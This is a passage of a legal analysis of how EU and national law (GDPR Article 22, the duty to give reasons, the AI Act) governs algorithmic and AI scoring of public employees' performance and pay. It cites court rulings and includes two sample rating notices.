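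On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, ride-hailing companies whose apps assign trips and set fares. In the cases on access to data, it found that Uber's systems for matching drivers with passengers and fixing fares in advance made automated decisions, because they significantly affected drivers' income. It reached the same view of the deductions and penalties that Ola applied to drivers' earnings. Ola's fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, which rated drivers without paying or fining them directly, also fell under Article 22. The companies had to explain the main factors behind these decisions and could not refuse on grounds of trade secrecy.

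In the third case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said a specialist team of employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021 and found no automated decision. The Court of Appeal disagreed, calling the human contribution little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. Regulators appear to have pursued similar complaints. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine on Uber.

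The Dutch rulings do not bind courts in other countries. Those on fares and deductions are the closest to a pay score, since losing access to an app is worse than losing a bonus. A civil servant can also ask, as the court did about the reviewers in Kraków, whether the manager knew enough to disagree with the software and whether anyone heard the employee before the rating became final. Under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, the reviewer must also have the authority to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data, so even a senior manager does not meet the standard if they see only the score.

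Applied to pay, these rulings and guidelines suggest the following classification:

| How the employer uses the software | An automated decision? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model's rating goes straight to payroll | Yes | No person takes part |
| A formula turns automatically logged output into a bonus | Yes | Nobody judges the work, even though the formula is simple |
| A model proposes ratings and managers almost never change them | Probably | The proposal settles the result in practice |
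| A manager reads the work and records a rating before seeing the model's | Probably not | The manager formed a view independently |
| Managers rate part of the work, a formula adds up the total and a committee can change it, as in Injazati | Probably not | People judge the work and control the result |

The third row will cause most of the disputes. Whether a manager's review improves the ratings is a separate question from whether it takes a decision outside Article 22.

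### What the employer must explain

If a score is an automated decision, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court explained what that means in C-203/22, the case over the €10 phone contract.

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, found her credit insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post on the case, her credit score was actually good. She asked how the assessment worked. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to explain, and a federal court upheld the order, but the company supplied nothing more. She then had to bring a further case against the body responsible for enforcement,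 and the Vienna court hearing it referred questions to the Court of Justice.

The Court held that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data the system used and how. Handing over the algorithm or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible to that person. The explanation is meant to let people use their rights under Article 22, and they need to understand a decision to contest it.

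The Court also pointed to counterfactual explanations, which state how the result would have changed if particular data about the person had been different. In the Injazati example, the head of employee relations could be told that a recorded satisfaction gain of 6% instead of 5% would have led to a Level 4 rating. The official would then know to check that entry against the original survey, which would show that the true figure was 8%. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it "could in particular be appropriate" to give such information. This wording does not require a counterfactual in every case, although the blog post presents it as part of what the explanation must contain.

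A counterfactual is most useful against calculation errors. It helps less with validity errors because it shows what would have raised the score, but not whether the score is a good measure. If the system ignores the training of new colleagues, for example, an official who does that work will find no counterfactual about it. If a quota gives 30 places in Level 4 to the highest scorers, the score an official needed also depends on everyone else's results, and the employer can state it only after the ranking is complete.

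Language models pose a harder problem. The word "actually" in the Court's formula suggests that an employer cannot answer a request with its published marking criteria if the model responded to something else. In tests by Corsi and colleagues, for example, the models' marks tracked many features of style that human marks did not. A ministry that scored reports with such a model would have to find out what drove the scores before it could explain them, for instance by rerunning the model on altered versions of a report and recording which changes affected the score. Dun & Bradstreet did not involve a language model, so it is still unclear how far an employer must go.

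Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The Court requires a company that makes this objection to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets. A ministry that buys scoring software should therefore ensure its contract gives it access to the method. Otherwise it will have to give an explanation that only its supplier can provide.

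The same procedure could help an official who loses a place under a quota because of a colleague's inflated score. The evidence is in the colleague's record, which the employer will refuse to hand over. If the employer cites the colleague's privacy, it would have to show the record to the authority or court, which could notice the error without the official ever seeing the record. This argument is untested, and a court might decide that the right of access, which concerns a person's own data, does not cover a colleague's score.

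### Rights that do not depend on Article 22

An employer can avoid Article 22 by giving managers real control over ratings, but officials keep other rights. Article 15 entitles them to a copy of their personal data, and Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected. The employer normally has one month to respond, which may be too late for a grievance with a shorter deadline, such as the five working days allowed in the UAE.

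These rights cover human judgements too. In Nowak (2017), a case brought by an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam, the Court held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. By the same reasoning, a manager's written comments on an official are personal data, as is any rating that the software proposed and the manager then changed. Under Nowak, a candidate cannot use the right to correction in Article 16 to improve wrong answers after the exam, but could use it if the examiners had mixed up two scripts. An official contesting a pay score can therefore use Article 16 against a wrong entry but will struggle to use it against an unfair judgement.

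A person's motive for requesting their data does not matter. In 2023, in case C-307/22, the Court held that a German patient could have a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them to prepare a claim against the dentist. An official may therefore request appraisal data for use in a pay dispute. For example, someone who narrowly missed "excellent" in Greece's 2023 appraisal could ask which data about them the process had used and whether any part of it was an automated decision. The answer might be the first clear account of how that appraisal used AI.

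Article 35 of the GDPR also requires employers to assess risks in advance, through a data protection impact assessment, when they evaluate people systematically and extensively "based on" automated processing and make decisions with significant effects from the results. The word "solely" does not appear, so a scheme in which a model recommends and a manager decides can still need an assessment. The GDPR does not require the employer to publish the assessment.

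### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law, known as the Digital Omnibus. Its version of Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed. It would also let the contract exception apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". This would remove the strongest argument available to public employees on contracts, that a manager could have rated them instead. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban.

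The governments of the member states have resisted the first change more than the second. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the governments' negotiators appeared to have dropped the new structure for Article 22. In April an explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that their text preserves the prohibition with limited exceptions. The text would move the idea behind the contract clause to a recital, stating that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could also have taken it. Recitals guide judges but do not bind them as articles do, so contract staff would lose some protection, but less than under the Commission's text. In June the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) recorded no further changes to these provisions.

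Either version would change little for appointed officials. In a May draft, the Council of the EU (2026) still listed minimum safeguards only for decisions based on contract or consent, and left the safeguards for other permitted decisions to the law authorising them. The legislators could have written the SCHUFA judgment's list of safeguards into the exception for decisions authorised by law, which would have settled the matter for civil servants.

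In a less noticed amendment, the Commission would let an organisation refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An employer might accuse any official who wants evidence for a pay dispute of such abuse, despite the ruling on the dental records. The governments' May draft would instead require demonstrable abusive intent, which would be much harder to show in someone who simply wants to check a score. By June, however, the negotiators were considering bracketed wording that would allow refusal on "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive or abusive.

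The package would also relax the duty to inform people about the use of their data. Civil servants would have some protection under one revised draft, which excluded employment and dealings with public authorities from this exemption, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU, has already gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most automated decisions that do not rely on sensitive data, but the organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A British official may therefore have fewer grounds than a Greek official to stop an automated rating, but similar rights to challenge it afterwards.

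EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, mentions changes on pseudonymised data, AI training and cookies but none on automated decisions. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The existing Article 22, including its prohibition and the Court's reading of it, will therefore still apply when EU employers settle their staff's 2026 ratings this winter.

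## What reasons must a government employer give for a score?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives civil servants little help if a manager really decides the rating. The duty to give reasons is older and applies whether a person or an AI system produced the score. It requires a public authority to explain its decision so that the person affected and a court can check it. Almost any employer can write a sentence that looks like a reason, so the protection this duty gives depends heavily on how much courts expect the reasons to contain.

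### Why a ministry owes reasons and a company often does not

A public authority may use its powers only for the purposes the law gives it. Nobody can check whether it has done so without knowing why it acted, so in most European legal systems the power comes with a duty to give reasons. Italy's law on administrative procedure expressly extends this duty to decisions about staff. A private employer that pays a discretionary bonus uses its own money under a contract. It must respect the contract, discrimination law and, in many countries, a general standard of fairness, but it often doesn't have to give its reasons until an employee sues.

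English law requires less of public authorities. The common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but judges impose one where fairness requires it. The Court of Appeal did so in 1991 for a prison officer named Cunningham, whom the Home Office had unfairly dismissed. The Civil Service Appeal Board awarded him £6,500, less than half of what an industrial tribunal would probably have given him, and refused to explain the figure. The court held that the board had to say enough to show whether its decision was lawful. An official whose pay is set by an unexplained score is in much the same position.

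Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the administration to give reasons as part of the right to good administration. The article binds the EU's own institutions and agencies, so a European Commission official can rely on it directly but a Greek tax clerk cannot. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) treats the article as reflecting a general principle, which also binds national authorities when they apply EU law. A ministry that rates its staff under a purely national pay scheme is probably not applying EU law. The ministry probably is applying EU law if the rating counts as an automated decision under the GDPR, or if the official alleges unequal pay between men and women. In other disputes, the duty has to come from national law.

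In *Unectef v Georges Heylens and others* (1987), the CJEU tied the duty to give reasons to the right to go to court. Heylens, a Belgian, coached the football team in Lille. The French authorities refused to recognise his Belgian diploma without giving reasons, and referred him to a committee's opinion that gave none either. He kept coaching, and the French coaches' union brought criminal proceedings against him. The Court held that he must be able to challenge the refusal before a judge, and that the judge must be able to find out the reasons for it. Heylens also needed the reasons himself to decide whether a court case was worth bringing.

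Under Heylens, an authority may give its reasons in the decision or later, on request, and owes them only for the final decision. On that view, a government employer must explain the rating set after calibration but not a manager's draft. The judgment concerned a fundamental right, the free movement of workers, and a bonus is a smaller matter. It has still been widely influential, and the official explanations to the Charter trace the wording of Article 41 partly to it.

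### When nobody can say why the software decided

A ministry cannot give reasons for a score if it does not know them. The CJEU faced the same problem in June 2022, in a case about air passengers. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive, police units compare passengers' booking data with databases and "pre-determined" criteria to pick out people for a closer look. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the scheme. The Court upheld the directive but limited the powers under it to what is strictly necessary, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

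The Court was wary of artificial intelligence because of its opacity, regardless of its accuracy. Rotenberg (2022) quotes its remark that this opacity might make it "impossible to understand the reason why" a program had flagged someone. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the Court connected this to the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter. A passenger who cannot learn why the program flagged them cannot argue that it was wrong. The Court therefore required that passengers be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The police may keep the criteria themselves secret at first, but a judge, and normally the passenger, must be able to examine them.

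The judgment also rules out self-learning systems that can change their assessment process without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* treats this passage as one of the more important in the decision. Rotenberg calls it a red line for machine learning, which seems too broad. The Court was interpreting the word "pre-determined" in a security directive, and a model that its developers freeze before use does not change its own criteria. The ruling does not ban such a model from staff appraisal.

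The argument about remedies applies more readily to pay scores, because it concerns anyone who needs to know why a program reached a result. A ministry also has less excuse for secrecy than a police unit that fears terrorists will evade its criteria, although it may worry that staff will game them. If the ministry cannot find out why a model gave a report 62 points instead of 75, it cannot give reasons for the score and should not base a rating on it.

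### The German customs officer

Germany's Federal Administrative Court (*Bundesverwaltungsgericht*, or BVerwG) has explained in the most detail what giving reasons for an appraisal involves. The full text of its leading judgment, of 17 September 2015, is in *Beamtenrecht* (2016), a notice from the Landesanwaltschaft Bayern, the office that represents Bavaria in the administrative courts.

A customs officer's appraisal covering three years consisted almost entirely of ticks and contained no sentence about him. His superiors had marked 24 competencies on a scale from A ("outstandingly developed") to F ("very weakly developed"), giving him four Cs and twenty Ds. His overall rating was "fully meets the requirements", with 7 points out of 15. A lower court had held that every mark needed a written explanation.

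The BVerwG disagreed about the individual marks. An employer may use ticks if the criteria are specific enough and a text defines each level. Once the official objects, the employer has to explain the marks, with examples or more detailed judgements, until the official can see how it reached them and they are no longer what the court called formulaic assertions. The employer can still give this explanation in court, but it may then have to pay the costs of the case even if it wins.

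The court had practical grounds for excusing managers from explaining every tick. A judgement about three years of work comes from many small impressions, and a manager who had to name particular incidents would give them more weight than they had. Managers would also have to keep a running file on everyone, which would be expensive and damage trust. These grounds are weaker for software, which can log every input at almost no cost. But the worry about false weight still applies, because someone who explains a model's score by picking out one feature of a report may exaggerate that feature's effect.

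The overall rating, by contrast, normally needs its own reasons, even if they are short, because the employer weighs the individual marks against each other to reach it and later decisions rest mainly on the result. The more uneven the marks, the more the employer has to explain. It can leave the reasons out only if no other rating was conceivable. The customs officer won a new appraisal because his individual marks had six levels, his overall rating had five, subdivided into points, and nobody had explained how one scale was converted into the other.

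### Can arithmetic be a reason?

Under the 2015 judgment, which matters for any scoring formula, the overall rating must follow plausibly from the individual marks but need not be their average. The court called a purely arithmetical rating unlawful unless a legal rule provides for it, because the overall rating is supposed to be a fresh judgement. Bavaria's administrative rules on appraisals, *VV-BeamtR*, also treat an overall rating that merely averages the marks as defective.

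In September 2020 the court held that an employer may give all the criteria equal weight, according to headnotes in *BVerwG zur Gleichgewichtung von Einzelmerkmalen in einer Regelbeurteilung* (2020), published by the BDK, a German detectives' union. The overall rating can then be calculated and needs no separate reasons. Landesanwaltschaft Bayern (2019) had already reported a similar ruling on an appraisal with seven equally weighted criteria. The union pointed out that its members' appraisals give some criteria more weight than others, so the 2020 ruling might not help their employers.

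The two lines are consistent. If someone has weighed the marks, the official needs to know how. If the weights are equal and public, the calculation already explains the result. A formula with unequal weights, such as Injazati's, falls between these two cases. It would probably need a basis in law, and Injazati's weights do appear in a cabinet resolution. In Germany the basic rules for appraisals have to be in legislation anyway, not just in administrative guidelines, according to the 2021 press release that Immich (2021) quotes. A machine-learning model is much further from the exception, because it may have thousands or billions of weights, none of which a legislature chose or an official could read.

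Later rulings settled who has to prove what:

- A marked drop in the overall rating needs reasons, even if the only thing that changed was the manager. The reasons for the overall rating must also be in the appraisal itself, according to the BDK's *BVerwG zur Begründungsbedürftigkeit einer nicht unerheblichen Verschlechterung im Gesamturteil der dienstlichen Beurteilung* (2016).
- The employer bears the burden of proof for the facts behind an appraisal, under the BVerwG's *Gewährleistung der hinreichenden Tatsachengrundlage einer dienstlichen Beurteilung* (2017). If the UAE's head of employee relations worked in Germany, the employer would have to prove that satisfaction rose by only 5%.
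- An official who finds the employer's explanation unconvincing has to name the points that are unclear or wrong, as the BDK's *BVerwG in Sachen dienstliche Beurteilung* (2018) reports. General dissatisfaction is not enough.

German appraisals mainly decide promotions, and the Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) relied partly on the constitutional rule that officials advance on merit. But it also relied on the rule of law and the right to effective judicial protection, which apply equally to pay.

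An official who wins such a case may gain little, because German judges do not rate the official themselves and usually order a new appraisal from the same employer. They check whether the employer followed its procedures, got the facts right, applied general standards and kept out irrelevant considerations. VG Bayreuth's *Begründungspflicht in einer Regelbeurteilung* (2026) repeated this list in February. In a German dispute decided in January 2026, the personnel department had told a manager that a sharply lower rating needed reasons. The manager added some but did not change the rating.

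### Marks and comments in EU staff reports

EU officials have a comparable right under their Staff Regulations, which require any decision that adversely affects an official to state its grounds. Staff reports have often combined marks with written comments, and EU judges treat the comments as the justification for the marks, so the two must be consistent. If a manager writes that someone handles difficult cases faster than anyone else in the unit but gives them a low mark for efficiency, the official can argue that the report is inconsistent. Because managers have wide discretion, the judges annul a report only when the inconsistency is obvious. They expect fuller reasons when a report is worse than the one before.

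The EU courts have accepted briefer reasons for examination results. In the Innamorati case (1996), about a candidate who had failed a recruitment competition for the European Parliament, the CJEU held that the marks alone were a sufficient statement of reasons because the selection board's deliberations are secret. Such exams are a weak comparison for a ministry's calibration committee, which reviews a year of each person's work, knows who they are and compares people who did different things. Exam candidates are anonymous and sit the same test on the same day.

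EU judges have accepted some pressure on ratings. From 2003 the European Commission marked its officials out of 20 and expected each department to average about 14. The EU's lower court accepted this target because managers could still give any individual the mark they thought right. A binding quota such as Injazati's leaves managers less freedom. Some ratings are then partly a result of the quota, so comments on the official's work cannot fully explain them.

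Language models would weaken the consistency test. The test works on human reports because a manager who has been unfair may find it hard to write a comment that fits the mark. A model that has given a report a low score can write a fluent criticism to match in seconds, whatever produced the score, so the comment would agree with the mark without explaining it. A judge who wanted to test the comment would have to look at the work itself, or at how the score changes when someone alters the text the model scored.

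### Courts on algorithms in government

Italian judges faced this problem after a 2015 reform, when the education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to schools across the country (Nicotra and Varone, 2019). Some teachers complained that it had sent them far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted, and nobody could tell them why.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, sided with the teachers in judgment no. 2270 (2019). It regarded the algorithm as an administrative rule written in technical language. The ministry therefore had to make it fully knowable, including who designed it, how it reached decisions, what it prioritized and which data it used. The ministry also had to translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges could read it. The court treated the inability to understand how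 the software had assigned the places as a defect in itself, so the teachers did not have to prove that a correct procedure would have sent them elsewhere.

That is a large advantage for anyone contesting a suspected validity error, since the employer holds nearly all the evidence. The first judgment, however, allowed software no discretion. In December 2019, the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* found no reason to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions, which would include most staff ratings. It set three conditions, which Carloni, in *I principi della legalità algoritmica*, calls transparency, non-exclusivity (a human must be able to check the decision and confirm or reject it) and non-discrimination. The judges also gave no weight to software companies' trade secrets, reasoning that a company that supplies tools for the exercise of public power accepts the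 transparency that goes with it. Italy has since written these principles into Article 30 of its 2023 public procurement code.

In its 2018 review of the data protection law (decision 2018-765 DC), France's Constitutional Council held that an authority must have enough command of its algorithm to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it worked in their case. If the authority cannot disclose how an algorithm works without breaching a legally protected secret, it may not rely on that algorithm alone. The Council also barred algorithms that revise their own rules from being the sole basis for a decision.

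French administrative law also gives people the right to ask how much an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, which data it used, where the data came from, and how it weighted them in their case. This right covers any individual decision that an authority bases on an algorithm, even if a person signs it. A French official whose manager accepted a model's proposal could therefore use this right without first showing, as Article 22 would require, that the manager approved the proposal without meaningful review.

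The Constitutional Council was more lenient in a 2020 case about university admissions. Universities could keep their selection criteria from applicants during the process, partly to protect the admission panels' deliberations. Afterwards they had to publish the criteria and say how far they had used an algorithm. A ministry could publish the same information after calibration without revealing what anyone said in the discussions.

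Spain's Supreme Court went furthest in granting access, in a case brought by Civio, a transparency foundation. BOSCO is a government program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio found that it was refusing people who qualified, and asked for its source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and the lower courts agreed. On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered access. It treated the transparency of such programs as a matter of democratic control, because they apply the law to people in place of an official.

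Source code can reveal a bug that affects everyone, while a letter to a single applicant would not. In pay disputes, access to the code would help a trade union more than one official with a few days to file a grievance. But BOSCO applies fixed rules, so someone can compare its code with the regulation line by line. A union would learn almost nothing about why a report scored 62 from the code that runs a language model. The prompt, the model version and the results of tests on altered reports would be more useful, but it is not yet clear whether a Spanish court would treat those as part of the same right.

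### Two notices for the same rating

The head of employee relations in the Injazati example lost Level 4 because someone recorded an 8% gain in staff satisfaction as 5%. Here is a notice that would fail the European courts' tests:

> The Calibration Committee has approved your final 2026 result of Level 3, "Meets Expectations". The Injazati system calculated this result objectively from your achievements and competencies, in line with Cabinet Resolution No. (161) of 2025 and the mandatory quotas. You may file a grievance within five working days.

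Even if every sentence is true, the official does not know the score or what decided the level, so any grievance would be based on guesswork. The ministry could send the same text to any Level 3 employee, which makes it a formulaic assertion in the German court's sense.

This notice would pass:

> Your rating for 2026 is Level 3 (81–100%), and your score is 99.7%. Objectives count for 70% of the score, and yours came to 102.8%: staff planning 106.1% (weight 40%), work environment 100.0% (30%) and support for decisions 101.2% (30%). We used two figures for the work environment. Employee satisfaction rose by 5% against a target of 5%, according to the entry your manager approved on 7 December, and you processed requests in 3 days against a target of 3. The attached table lists all eight figures and the record behind each. Competencies count for 30%, and yours came to 92.5%. Your manager rated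 you proficient in three and partially proficient in three. You were rated partially proficient in "Embracing Resilience" because your department kept using the old leave forms for four months after the new ones were ready. The reasons for the other two are attached. Software calculated the score from these figures with the published formula. No AI model rated your work or proposed a rating. The Calibration Committee reviewed your score and did not change it, and the quota for Level 4 did not affect your rating. If the recorded satisfaction gain had been 6%, your score would have been 101.8% and your rating Level 4. Level 3 allows a bonus of up to one month's salary. The Rewards and Incentives Committee will decide the amount and explain it separately. You may file a grievance within five working days. On request, we will show you the survey results and the committee's record of your case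 today or tomorrow.

The second notice contains the same mistake as the first, but the official would probably find it within a minute. Reasons can be adequate even if they are incorrect, but they must let the reader see where they might be wrong. The second notice also gives the detail courts ask for: the individual figures, the weights used to total them, the manager's grounds for any judgement, and the part the software played. Giving reasons only on request might satisfy Heylens, but with a deadline of five working days they belong in the notice.

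The notice takes more work to write if the quota was the cause. Suppose the satisfaction figure was right, the score was 106.3%, and the committee moved the official down because 50 people had qualified for 30 places. Without needing to name colleagues, an honest notice would include that reason, the official's position in the ranking, the score of the last person to get a place, and why the head of the ministry did not use the extra allowance.

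The committee can write that only if it used a method for choosing who moved down and kept a record of it. FAHR's *Injazati System* (2025), the English text of the resolution, makes personnel departments responsible for documenting the calibration process, while FAHR's procedures guide covers only documenting the final results. A ministry that followed the guide could have a list of ratings but no record of how it chose between two people with almost the same score. Neither text gives employees a right to see the record.

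If a language model proposed the rating, the notice should also list the documents the model read, give the rating it proposed, and state whether the manager had formed a view before seeing the proposal. The manager should then give reasons based on the work, for example that a report left out the costs of an option the minister had asked about. The official can check this against the report. The model's own explanation of its score is a poor substitute, because the model may have marked the report down for its style and then written a criticism of its content.

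## What do the new AI laws require of systems that evaluate staff?

A duty to give reasons starts once a ministry has rated someone, but the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), a 2024 regulation, mostly applies earlier, to the software itself and how an employer introduces it. Much like product safety law, it requires suppliers of risky systems ("providers") to test and document them, and organisations that use them ("deployers") to supervise them. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties by sixteen months for systems that evaluate staff, so no ministry has to meet them yet.

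### Which rating systems are high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses of AI. Point 4 includes systems that an employer uses to make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, or to monitor and evaluate people's performance. A system whose scores set pay fits both descriptions. Point 4 refers to contracts only in connection with promotion and termination, so its other provisions should protect appointed officials as well as contract staff.

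Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking appraisal forms for missing entries.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the grammar of a manager's comments.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment.
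- It does preparatory work, such as translating documents before a manager reads them.

These exemptions don't cover a system that profiles people, because Article 6(3) makes such a system high-risk in every case. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. The first aspect the GDPR lists is performance at work, so software that rates an official is profiling almost by definition. A supplier can't avoid this by arguing that its model scores documents, not people, if the score for a report is used in its writer's appraisal.

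A manager's involvement therefore matters much less here than under Article 22 of the GDPR. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, may class a system as high-risk even if a manager formally decides, provided its output heavily influences how workers are evaluated. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement counts only as evidence that the system's task is minor, for example because the task is preparatory.

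Software that tracks a whole office is harder to classify. Greece's target bonus depends on an office's indicators, and a system that monitors them may not profile anyone. Its supplier could therefore try to use the exemption, though the system could still be high-risk if its output decided who was paid.

Providers that rely on the exemption must document why it applies and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed abolishing this registration, and its slides for national officials, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), presented the change as a saving for companies. The legislators kept the registration, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, removed the summary of the provider's grounds from the entry. A trade union will be able to see which condition a provider relied on but not why the provider thought it applied. National authorities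 can still ask for the full assessment.

### Would a fixed formula count as AI?

The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its recitals exclude systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give ordinary spreadsheets as an example of an excluded system. The Act does not apply to the UAE's federal government, but if a Greek ministry copied Injazati's formula, it would almost certainly not count as AI under the Act, because people chose every weight and band boundary and the software only does arithmetic. An official contesting a wrong entry would have to rely on the GDPR, which also covers simple formulas, and on national law.

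Other systems are harder to classify. The guidelines count expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules written by human specialists, as AI. A program with 300 if-then rules about what makes a good case file might therefore qualify, even though it learned nothing from data. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law firm's blog post on an earlier version of the guidelines, found no obvious logic behind their examples.

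The guidelines exclude some systems connected with well-established methods such as linear regression, and treat long use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing. A supplier could therefore argue that a statistical model like Washington's value-added model is not AI, even though teachers cannot recalculate their scores. The argument is doubtful because the passage concerns software for mathematical optimisation, not rating people. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

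Injazati's suggested performance targets would probably count as AI if a model generates them. A tool that offers the same targets to everyone in a role might count as preparatory work. If it used an employee's past results to choose the targets, it would be profiling that employee and so would be high-risk.

### What the employer must do

The first duty is human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Article 26 requires the ministry to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. This oversight covers the system as a whole, and the Act does not require anyone to review a particular official's rating.

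The ministry must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short when pay is set annually. If a model scores a report in March 2028 and the official learns the rating in January 2029, the record of that score may already have been deleted. Staff can argue that a suitable period for a pay system runs at least until the deadline for a challenge has passed. That could mean keeping logs for years, since Greece's 2023 appraisal results took almost three years to arrive.

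Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected staff and their representatives. It must also inform individuals if the system makes or helps make decisions about them. The Act does not give unions a veto, although national law may give staff a stronger role. The notice need not include anyone's score or the reasons for it. It is useful mainly because staff learn that the system exists and can ask about it.

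Public bodies must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system. The ministry has to describe how it will use the software, who will be affected, what harm could follow and how people will oversee the system. It must also set out what it will do if the harm occurs, including its arrangements for complaints. This complaints requirement is the closest the Act comes to requiring an internal appeal, and it sets no standard for one. A ministry could complete that part of the assessment by describing a grievance committee with no access to the model's output.

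The 2026 amendments let a ministry reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment for this purpose. They also let employers, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to check whether a system disadvantages a group. This removes one excuse for not comparing groups' scores, but the amendments expressly create no duty to compare them.

The provider must register the system in a public database, and a public authority must register its own use of it. The authority's entry includes a summary of the impact assessment, and the authority may not use a system that the provider has not registered. A union could therefore find out that a ministry uses a rating model, and what risks the ministry identified, without filing a request.

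A ministry that tells a general-purpose chatbot to rate its staff gives the product a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, the ministry then becomes the provider and must meet a provider's obligations in addition to these duties. The chatbot's original provider must normally help with documentation and technical access, but the amended article removes that obligation if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The ministry would then have to document the model without any right to the original provider's help.

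### The right to an explanation

When a deployer bases a decision about a person on the output of a high-risk system, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives that person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if a manager exercised real judgment. If a language model gave a report 62 points and the manager read the report before settling on Level 3, the official could ask how the score affected the decision.

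The right under Article 86 applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the official considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. An official who suspects discrimination can easily claim such harm, but one who lost a bonus to a typing mistake would have to explain which right was affected. The article sets no deadline for the reply. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, and EU or national law may also make exceptions. A "main element" of a decision is vaguer than the "procedure and principles actually applied" that the Court of Justice requires for automated decisions under the GDPR, so a ministry might try to satisfy it with a list of the factors the manager considered.

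The Act does not give the official a right to have the rating changed. Anyone can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act, and the authority can order a provider or ministry to fix a system or stop using it, but it does not decide what an individual's rating should have been. Each member state chooses to what extent its public bodies can be fined. The official can use the explanation as evidence in a grievance or lawsuit under another law.

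### When the duties begin

The 2026 amendments set a new timetable under which some provisions formally apply before they have any effect. In December 2025 the European Commission told national officials that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Article 86 therefore has no practical effect until then.

| Rule | Formally applies from | Has practical effect from |
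|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk classification, including the exemption | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight and logs | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice to staff and their representatives | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
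| Registration | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

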